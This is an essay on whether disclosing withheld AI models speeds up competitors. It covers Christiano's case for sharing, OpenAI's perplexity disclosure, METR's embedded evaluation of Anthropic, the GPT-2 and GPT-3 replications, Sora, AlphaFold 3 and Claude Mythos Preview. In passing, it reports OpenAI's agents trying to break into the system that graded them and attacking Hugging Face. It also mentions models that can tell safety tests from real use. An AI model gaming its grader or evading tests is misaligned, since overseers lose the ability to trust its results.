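Even among companies, ChatGPT may have changed how rivals interpret an announcement. In 2021 a laboratory could treat LaMDA as a research project with no obvious market. Since then, every large developer has seen a language model become a mass product within weeks, and may take news of a withheld model as a sign that a release is coming. The muted response to LaMDA is therefore a doubtful guide to how rivals would respond to a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to chosen partners in April 2026.

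## The view that withheld capabilities should be made public

On this view, a powerful model that nobody outside its developer knows about is more dangerous than one the developer has announced. Supporters can accept that announcements speed up rivals. But they argue that governments, researchers and the public have to know what AI can do before they can prepare for it, and that this knowledge is worth having somewhat less time to prepare. They conclude that a developer that withholds a model should report what the model can do, even if it keeps the method secret.

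People who see only Anthropic's released models can miss how fast the company is progressing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. On 5 November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the speed-up to three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

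Adding newer unreleased models strengthened the evidence for an acceleration but did not greatly change its estimated size. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the estimated speed-up was 1.7 times in the document published with the Haiku 5.5 model, and 1.9 times after METR added the unreleased models. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it includes the first.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

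Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, asked him to write it, but the views were his own. He was especially interested in language-model agents, programs that let a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps. He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, results and descriptions of what agents did well and badly. He also favored sharing small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. He was writing about existing systems rather than secret ones, but the argument may be stronger for a withheld model, because outsiders can't test it themselves.

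Christiano sees two ways sharing can speed up AI. People who had underestimated the models may invest more, and better tests may help researchers improve them. He thinks both effects are real but fairly small. The people pushing hardest already know the models well and are already running into limits on computing power, money and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm adds little. He also thinks that recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and general gains in efficiency, which don't depend on a detailed picture of what models can do.

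He weighs this against the preparation that sharing makes possible. A developer that underestimates its own model may protect its weights too weakly, or trust a safety test that the model can distinguish from real use. Governments respond largely to dangerous capabilities, so whether they act may depend on evidence about capabilities, unless an AI system causes a visible disaster first. Good evidence also makes it harder to defend a reckless policy by claiming that the models are weak.

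He then argues that some of the lost time is recovered later, because investing more now uses up the easy improvements and makes it harder to multiply spending again. For work on agents, he guesses that speeding up progress by one day gives back about half a day later, though he would accept anything from nothing to 0.9 of a day. He also guesses that a day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the dangerous behaviour directly. On those figures the trade breaks even, since the half day regained is worth as much as the full day lost. For policy work he expects later days to be worth even more, which would make the trade favourable.

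Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration, and he thinks realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He had no measurements to support either figure and didn't claim to have any.

The estimate has also aged, by his own reasoning. He treated a day lost in 2023 as less important than a day lost later. If METR is right that AI is now speeding up AI research, much of that later period has arrived. An announcement that hurries rivals at the end of 2026 loses more important days and leaves less time to regain them. Information is also more valuable now, so the balance may still favour sharing, but applying the ratio of 5 to 10 to the present would require a new argument.

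The essay's separate argument about agents has held up less well. Christiano was relaxed about speeding up agents in particular because he considered them an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, since they work in steps that people can read and judge. He thought they might become about as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking (attempts to get a high score without doing the task) appeared. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system that graded them. One commenter on the essay accepted that sharing was good overall but doubted that agents were good for safety, expecting developers to train them more and more on final results. That position looks sensible today, and the case for sharing capability information doesn't depend on agents being safe.

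### The public, governments and competitors

Much of the disagreement about openness comes from treating everyone outside the developer as one audience. The public, governments and competitors can do different things with the same information, and only competitors can use it to build a better model.

Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that the year's main advances had come in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use. It also argued that people can't prepare for progress they don't notice. Withholding models makes progress even harder for the public to notice. A plain account of what the model did, how reliably, and with how much human help would be enough for voters and schools, who don't need training details. Competitors would learn from it that the capability is feasible, but little about how to achieve it.

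Governments need more detail, because they have to decide which failures to regulate and how urgently, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. The developer could describe a withheld model to officials in a confidential report, either voluntarily or under a legal duty, without informing rivals, as long as the report didn't leak.

The effect of disclosure on competitors is the hardest to judge. A laboratory that learns what another's model did in testing can guard against the same behaviour in its own, but it can also hurry in response. Fudenberg and Koh use a model to study whether seeing a rival's position makes a race safer.

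Several proposals would have developers disclose more about models they haven't released. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR proposed in October 2026 that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish assessments promptly and disclose where they had limited access or removed text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing. He noted that Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models, a category that excludes withheld ones.

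More demanding versions of this view would also have developers publish their most important internal measurements and let employees speak about how the company uses its models. The objection is that such disclosures could show rivals which line of research works and help them raise money. A rule that bound every developer would at least remove the unfairness, since each would learn about the others in return, but it could still speed up all of them.

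### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that laboratories normally keep as trade secrets. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use one measure, *perplexity*, to compare their models and agree on limits. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this.

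Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, … *pₙ*, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose that a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity is about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, so it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI took its measurements on its own internal code, and they cover *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data.

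| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model he does not name | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | Further "transformative" abilities that he can't yet identify |

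(The perplexity column converts OpenAI's figures, assuming they use natural logarithms.) Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart also shows an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2, so the disclosure covers a withheld model as well as old products.

Under Pachocki's "common limits", developers would promise not to train past a certain level, set by perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Such a limit would be stricter than a rule about release because a developer couldn't satisfy it by keeping the model in-house.

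Much of the proposal is still unspecified. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not give a first limit or a date. According to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also hadn't said what the milestone was, how anyone would measure it, or who would check.

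Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded by reporting that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and hoped other companies would follow. The commentator Nathan Calvin suspected that the unredacted METR report already contained the equivalent scores for Anthropic, and urged the company to release them. Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to publish, but thought securities law might prevent the company from doing so until its post-listing "quiet period" ended on 14 December.

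Others questioned the measure. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how it took the measurements. The most damaging objection seems to be Mowshowitz's, that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved greatly through later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that improvement. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, which is presumably one reason he wants to include other measurements.

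Rivals could, to some extent, use the same figures as a target. A laboratory whose best model scores 0.80 now has a reason to think that reaching 0.76 would bring a leap in mathematics, and that something else of value lies near 0.7. Pachocki also writes that AI could help produce a flood of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. These statements are what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because competitors can learn from them which of many possible investments OpenAI expects to succeed.

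Most rivals, however, can't compare their models with OpenAI's on this scale, because their models divide text into tokens differently and they don't have OpenAI's internal code to test on. Microsoft could make the comparison only because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same system of tokens. That difficulty protects OpenAI to some degree, but it also prevents developers from using the figures as a common limit. If developers agree on a measure that lets outsiders check who has stopped at the limit, each developer will also be able to see exactly how far it trails the leader. OpenAI disclosed the scores without the method behind them, so the risk is probably that rivals will be more motivated, rather than that they will find it easier to copy the work. Microsoft's quick reply shows that a rival will compare itself with the leader when it can, but it doesn't show that Microsoft sped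 up.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims without everything behind them being published. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination among governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

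Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

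In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and they share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

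METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress came from a separate, earlier arrangement, but it shows what this kind of compromise can produce. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

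The public therefore got a conclusion but had to trust METR for most of the evidence. Competitors also got information from METR, which reported that more computing power did not explain the acceleration and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of it, with great uncertainty. Even without the roadmap, this finding would be valuable to a laboratory that had doubted whether AI tools could speed up its research. But few frontier laboratories are likely to have doubted it by November 2026, since OpenAI was describing similar contributions from its own models.

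How much trust evaluators deserve depends on their independence. A Reuters report carried by CNA says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that experts worry because the companies choose who reviews them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who backed Amodei's call, suggested that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, evaluators might be almost the only outsiders who knew what the best models could do, and their independence could matter more.

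### Warnings as advertising

Critics suspect that companies warn about their models partly to sell them. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release also implies that it is extremely capable, which customers and investors can't test. Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the tension between warning about a technology and raising money to build it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the interpretation that the essay was a marketing ploy, but chooses to take the essay at face value.

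Anthropic's share prospectus gave the critics some support. Mowshowitz quotes its statement that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* makes a milder version of the charge against OpenAI, suggesting that the perplexity figures also kept the company in the news and made it the standard for others to follow.

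One reply is that Amodei's warnings haven't changed with his commercial interests. *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* (2026), a newsletter essay, points out that he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and after Anthropic took the lead. This answers the accusation that he began to favour regulation only once it would protect his position. The warnings may still have helped Anthropic commercially, since a company in second place can also gain by seeming to have something powerful.

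METR's findings are some evidence against the charge. According to KSL, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates" how fast the company was accelerating, whereas a company trying to impress investors with its speed would probably exaggerate it. This isn't decisive, because a company might also boast about its products while playing down its risks. The critics point to suggestive timing but offer no evidence that a particular warning brought in customers or money.

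A developer's warning can be both sincere and profitable, and a rival that believes it may speed up its own work whatever the motive. The motive matters more to the other audiences, because a warning written to impress investors can leave out the details that would make it useful. An official who hears only that a model is too dangerous to release doesn't know whether to protect hospitals from cyberattacks or tighten the rules on ordering DNA.

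## How much rivals can rebuild from a paper or demonstration

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it considered too risky to release in full. By the end of September, outsiders had put three models of about the same size online. This is the best-documented example of what people can do with an announcement when they can't get the model. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, Shevlane asked both OpenAI's staff and the people who copied GPT-2 what they had been trying to do.

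### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and built it in four sizes. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, cited "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for publishing only a much smaller version. In May the company switched to a plan to release larger versions step by step, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The sizes below, counted in weights, come from Solaiman and colleagues. OpenAI's first figures for the smaller models were slightly lower.

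| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The paper and part of the code |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release so far |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

To rebuild a model like GPT-2, a competitor needed code, data and computing power, and the computing power was the expensive part. OpenAI's paper explained the design, and the published code covered part of the work. OpenAI didn't release its training data, but it had collected the text from public web pages, so others could gather something similar.

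An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that a rival's news had influenced how the company handled GPT-2. In January 2019 Google had published a blog post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and had listed writing long, realistic articles among its possible uses. The employee expected Google to publish such models in the ordinary way and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first. Google's passing mention of an application was therefore enough to affect how OpenAI presented a finished model, though it did not affect how fast OpenAI did research.

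Many specialists thought there was little to copy. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academics who work on language reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Shevlane judges that the quality of the text was new but the basic methods were not. If so, specialists learned mainly that a familiar method, with more data and computing power, would produce long passages of coherent text.

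### The copies

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI started work in April 2019 and published a similar model, Grover, in late May. They trained it on news articles to write fake ones, so they could study how to detect them. They held back the largest version at first, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after little more than a web search of their names. They also published all of their training code, which OpenAI had not done.

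In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and intended to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and had almost no experience with the tools. He had a paper and most of the code to work from, and told Shevlane that OpenAI's code supplied "basically 80% of what you need". Google gave him free computing power, which he valued at about $43,000. His model was as large as the original but turned out to be much weaker. Grover's lead author thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably some wrong training settings.

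Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of GPT-2's full size on 22 August, two days after OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released one. Its test scores were generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 and better than those of the second largest. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains that they adapted Grover's code and barely changed its settings. The Grover team had withheld its best model, but the two students, who had no background in language modelling, were able to build an equivalent using the team's code. They did so even though OpenAI's researchers never answered their technical questions.

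The students put the cost of training the model once at about $50,000. Shevlane reports that they used around $500,000 of free computing in total, because they trained ten versions, though the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. The gap between these figures matters when estimating how well cost protects a withheld model. A copier has to pay for failed attempts as well as the successful one, but a second copier can learn from the first one's failures. The price also falls with time. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how anyone could by then retrain the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had never withheld.

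In September 2019 the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that let users specify the style of the text. The Grover team then released its largest version, saying that similar models were already available.

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it didn't name them all. The true number may have been higher. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got, and companies rarely discuss unpublished systems with a competitor. The count also doesn't distinguish groups that copied GPT-2 from groups that were already building something similar.

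Companies with more money soon trained larger models of the same kind. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, had trained one with 8.3 billion weights by August, more than five times the size of the full GPT-2. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in early 2020. Neither company published the weights, but NVIDIA published its code.

Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs said they would not release anything larger than OpenAI had, even though AI21 thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA had withheld its weights to avoid bad publicity. The announcement seems to have made some rivals more cautious about publishing models, but there is no sign that it slowed their training. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field an example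 of a complete staged release.

### Why people copied it

Leahy was attracted to GPT-2 partly because it was off limits, which he told Shevlane makes something "more enticing" to a hacker. He also assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the attention appealed to him. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained the possible misuses to him on a call but did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very powerful AI safe, persuaded him. The researcher conceded that publishing GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that developers of more dangerous models would one day need a norm of taking their time. Leahy didn't want to be the one to break that norm, so he never published the model.

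Gokaslan and Cohen wrote that they rebuilt the largest GPT-2 model because OpenAI hadn't released it, and that their success showed how many others could do the same. They also thought defenders needed the model, since large language models were the best available tools for detecting text from other language models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication.

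Commercial competition also played a part, mostly between hardware sellers. The Grover team, Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud service. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its chips because, for a while, training a GPT-2-sized model was much easier on them than on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's code then made the job easier on NVIDIA's chips. After the publicity around Leahy, Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

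None of the copiers Shevlane interviewed was trying to overtake OpenAI, so they were not racing it in the sense used here. They were reacting to its announcement, and sometimes to its refusal to release. But they affected the race indirectly, by publishing code and data that companies in the race could use.

### If OpenAI had released the full model at once

If OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model on 14 February 2019, anyone could have run it that day. People who wanted to misuse it would have had it roughly four to seven months sooner, going by Shevlane's estimate of how long the staged release delayed them. Leahy and the Brown students would not have needed to rebuild it. Grover and NVIDIA's model might well have appeared anyway, because Grover's developers wanted a model specialised in news and NVIDIA wanted to show how to train a far larger one.

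A big company would have gained little from having the weights. It would have saved a training run of about $50,000 and some engineering work, but it would still have needed to train a larger model to overtake OpenAI. The paper was more useful to such a company, and OpenAI published it anyway. Withholding the weights delayed students and petty criminals much more than it delayed OpenAI's competitors.

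A full release of GPT-2 might even have caused less excitement. OpenAI's refusal to release the full model made news far outside the field and gave GPT-2 a mystique that drew in Leahy. But if OpenAI had released it, companies that withheld their own weights out of respect for OpenAI's caution would probably have published them. Both effects seem real, and there is no good way to tell which was larger.

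This comparison is only between releasing a model and announcing it. Measuring the effect of the announcement itself on the race would require a comparison with not announcing at all. Google was already working on similar designs in January 2019, so silence would probably not have kept the idea from OpenAI's strongest rival for long.

### GPT-3 and the value of knowing that it works

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access through its API and kept the weights private. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report, examines how the ability to build GPT-3 and eight similar models spread.

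DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful attempt to explicitly replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. Meta gave the weights to researchers it approved.

Cottier attributes the difference to what each developer lacked. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but before GPT-3 they did not appreciate how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they get larger. OpenAI's existence proof (an *idea hazard*, in Bostrom's terms) was enough for them to build their own models.

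Everyone else also needed money and experience. Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $49 million, including experiments and failed runs, and that OPT-175B cost about $6 million two years later, partly because of better chips and published tools. He was 85% confident that no university, independent group or very small company had built such a model alone in those two years. The price of computing was the main barrier to rebuilding GPT-3, whereas GPT-2 had cost little enough for a sponsor to pay a student's computing bill.

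The study also roughly estimates how much time the details of the method save. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that tried and failed to replicate GPT-3, saved about a month by copying its published training settings. The lack of public training code delayed the group by perhaps two months, and Meta by only about two weeks. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance grows with scale, about six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either. By these estimates, the insight mattered more to a strong competitor than the details did.

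The six-month estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months, so an effect of only a few weeks would not be surprising. Cottier says that many of his estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten and that he generalises from a handful of cases. This estimate has some support from Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Gopher paper and told Cottier that GPT-3 had added an organisational push at DeepMind. But DeepMind seems to have been working on Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3 appeared, which suggests that the news made an existing project bigger or more urgent.

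Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that made it easier or more likely for others to build such models, ahead of sponsored computing and free software. But the GPT-3 paper attracted little public attention when it came out. Interest surged about seven weeks later, when people with access to the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working code. Most of the publicity came from outsiders who could use the model, and a fully withheld model would have had no such users. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear that an announcement alone is enough.

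### Sora and AlphaFold 3

OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that generates video from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024. It published clips of up to a minute and gave access to safety testers and some artists and film-makers. Its technical report explained the general approach, which was to cut videos into small patches and train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to turn random noise into clean patches. The report left out the model's size, its training data and the details an engineer would need to rebuild it.

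In June the Chinese company Kuaishou opened its video model, Kling, to users in China. Luma AI launched Dream Machine a few days later, and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha followed within weeks. OpenAI did not release Sora to paying customers until December, so for about six months the public could use several rival models but not Sora.

OpenAI's preview of Sora showed that a model could keep people and objects fairly consistent for a whole minute, which few people had seen before, but it revealed much less about how to build one. Researchers had already published the idea of using transformers this way by 2022. A project called Open-Sora tried to rebuild the model in public and had released code and weights by March 2024. Its developers knew the outline of the method, but their early clips were only seconds long and much cruder than Sora's. Runway had been selling a video generator since 2023 and would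 have built a better one even if OpenAI had not shown Sora. The preview may have made Runway hurry, but we can't tell from the dates.

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs built AlphaFold 3 to predict the shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, such as DNA and potential drugs. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 with a detailed description of the algorithms but no code. Scientists could use the model for non-commercial work through a free website, but it had a daily limit and did not let them test drug-like molecules of their own choosing. Hundreds signed a letter of protest, because a journal normally expects authors to share the code that others need to check a result. Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November, with the weights available to academics on request.

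By then others had rebuilt it. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August and reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, followed with Chai-1 in September. In November a group at MIT published Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely. Frustration over access drove some of this work, as it had with GPT-2. Drug companies had another reason to want alternatives, because the terms of both the website and the later release excluded them.

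AlphaFold 3 is also close to a test of whether rivals gain more from knowing that something is feasible or from knowing the method. Google DeepMind published accuracy figures for an early version in October 2023 but said little about how it worked. No open model of similar accuracy appeared in the six months between that announcement and the *Nature* paper, but one appeared less than four months after the paper. This is a single case, and some of the teams may have started because of the earlier figures. Still, it suggests that a full description can matter a great deal when the design is the hard part. With GPT-3, the main difficulty was deciding to spend the money, and the news that it worked was more useful to rivals than the description of the method.

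### What the delays can show

| Model | Announced | Withheld at first | First comparable rival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Larger models, training data, part of the code | Brown students' copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Weights and training code | Gopher, trained by December 2020 | 7 months |
| Sora | February 2024 | The model and most technical details | Kling, June 2024 | Just under 4 months |
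| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Code and weights | HelixFold3, August 2024 | Just under 4 months |

The entries in the last column aren't directly comparable. The Brown students published a model that anyone could download, Kuaishou opened a product, and DeepMind trained Gopher in private. Such secrecy makes rivals look slower than they are. DeepMind announced Gopher only in December 2021, so an outsider would have measured 19 months between GPT-3 and Gopher instead of 7. Cottier thinks DeepMind could have published about nine months earlier and waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

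The length of the delay between an announcement and a rival's launch also can't establish whether the rival built on the announcement. A rival that launches within a few months may have begun work before the announcement, as Anthropic must have done with Claude Opus 5 before Kimi K3 came out. A delay of a year or more gives the rival time to start from nothing, but also to have the idea independently.

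What the rival built is better evidence. HelixFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 closely follow the design in the AlphaFold 3 paper, and the Brown students wrote down whose work they were copying and why. In these cases the publication clearly caused the copy. There is no comparable evidence linking Kling to Sora. Irving's testimony about Gopher supports an effect on DeepMind's priorities, but he does not say when DeepMind would otherwise have built the model.

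The cases are famous partly because rivals caught up. Withheld models that nobody tried to match are harder to list, and including them would make announcements look less powerful. Google's LaMDA might be one such model for 2021.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag of openly published models behind closed ones is a broader measure of how long a developer's lead lasts. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. These estimates use different methods, and the latest predates the models of 2026, but the gap had clearly narrowed by October 2025.

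Epoch counts the lag from a closed model's release, after which other developers can test the model and even train their own on its answers. A three-month lag therefore doesn't mean that rivals can rebuild a withheld model in three months. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and an open model matches it in September, the measured lag is three months, although the company had the capability eight months before the open model did. A developer that announces its results in January and never releases the model gives competitors only the paper and the scores to work from.

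## Whether rivals sped up after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it in detail, but would not sell it to the public. It released a version for general use, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. The two months between are the clearest test of whether rivals react to an announcement, because anything they did after 9 June could have been a response to the release.

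The test has two problems. First, Mythos Preview was in limited access, not fully withheld. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven outside partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. These partners included Google and Microsoft, which both build competing models. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Second, the start date is unclear, because before the announcement many partners had used the model for several weeks and a leak in March had revealed that it existed.

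### What Anthropic disclosed, and why

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic therefore limited partners to defensive work and offered up to $100 million of free use.

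Anthropic acted publicly mainly because other, perhaps less careful, developers would soon have similar models. It wanted defenders to repair as much software as possible first, and it invited other AI companies to help set standards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, adds that the company wanted to record what it had learned while it developed the next models and their safeguards. The company had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't selling commercially. Its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

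The first reason depends on competitors having been on track to reach this level within months anyway. In that case, the announcement could not speed them up by much, and defenders would gain time they badly needed. But Anthropic also wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which is an argument to governments for racing.

Rivals could learn little about training methods from the system card, which describes the data only in general terms, as a mix of public information, private datasets and text generated by other models. They may have learned more from the price. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens, five times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.5. From that price, a competitor could reasonably guess that Mythos Preview was a very large model.

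Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company could hardly have kept the model secret for much longer with more than 50 organisations using it. Without an announcement, rumours would probably have spread, and rivals would have been less sure how good the model was.

### How close OpenAI already was

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released on 23 April.

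| Model | AISI's network attack, complete runs | Epoch AI's cyber index, months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not stated; very close to GPT-5.5 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 7 (likely range 3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 3 (likely range 1 to 5) |

The last column comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, most of them tests of writing exploits. Epoch AI also explains that the stronger version is the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. The rise from 3 to 6 therefore does not show two months of progress after the announcement. (With ten attempts each, it could also be partly luck.)

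GPT-5.5 matched the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview on the network attack, so OpenAI was close behind Anthropic, though the stronger version scores clearly higher on Epoch's index. OpenAI can't have gotten this close by reacting to the announcement, because it released GPT-5.5 only sixteen days later. Pretraining a model takes months, and a developer also has to train it further to follow instructions and use tools, test it for dangerous abilities, and prepare the computers that will run it for customers.

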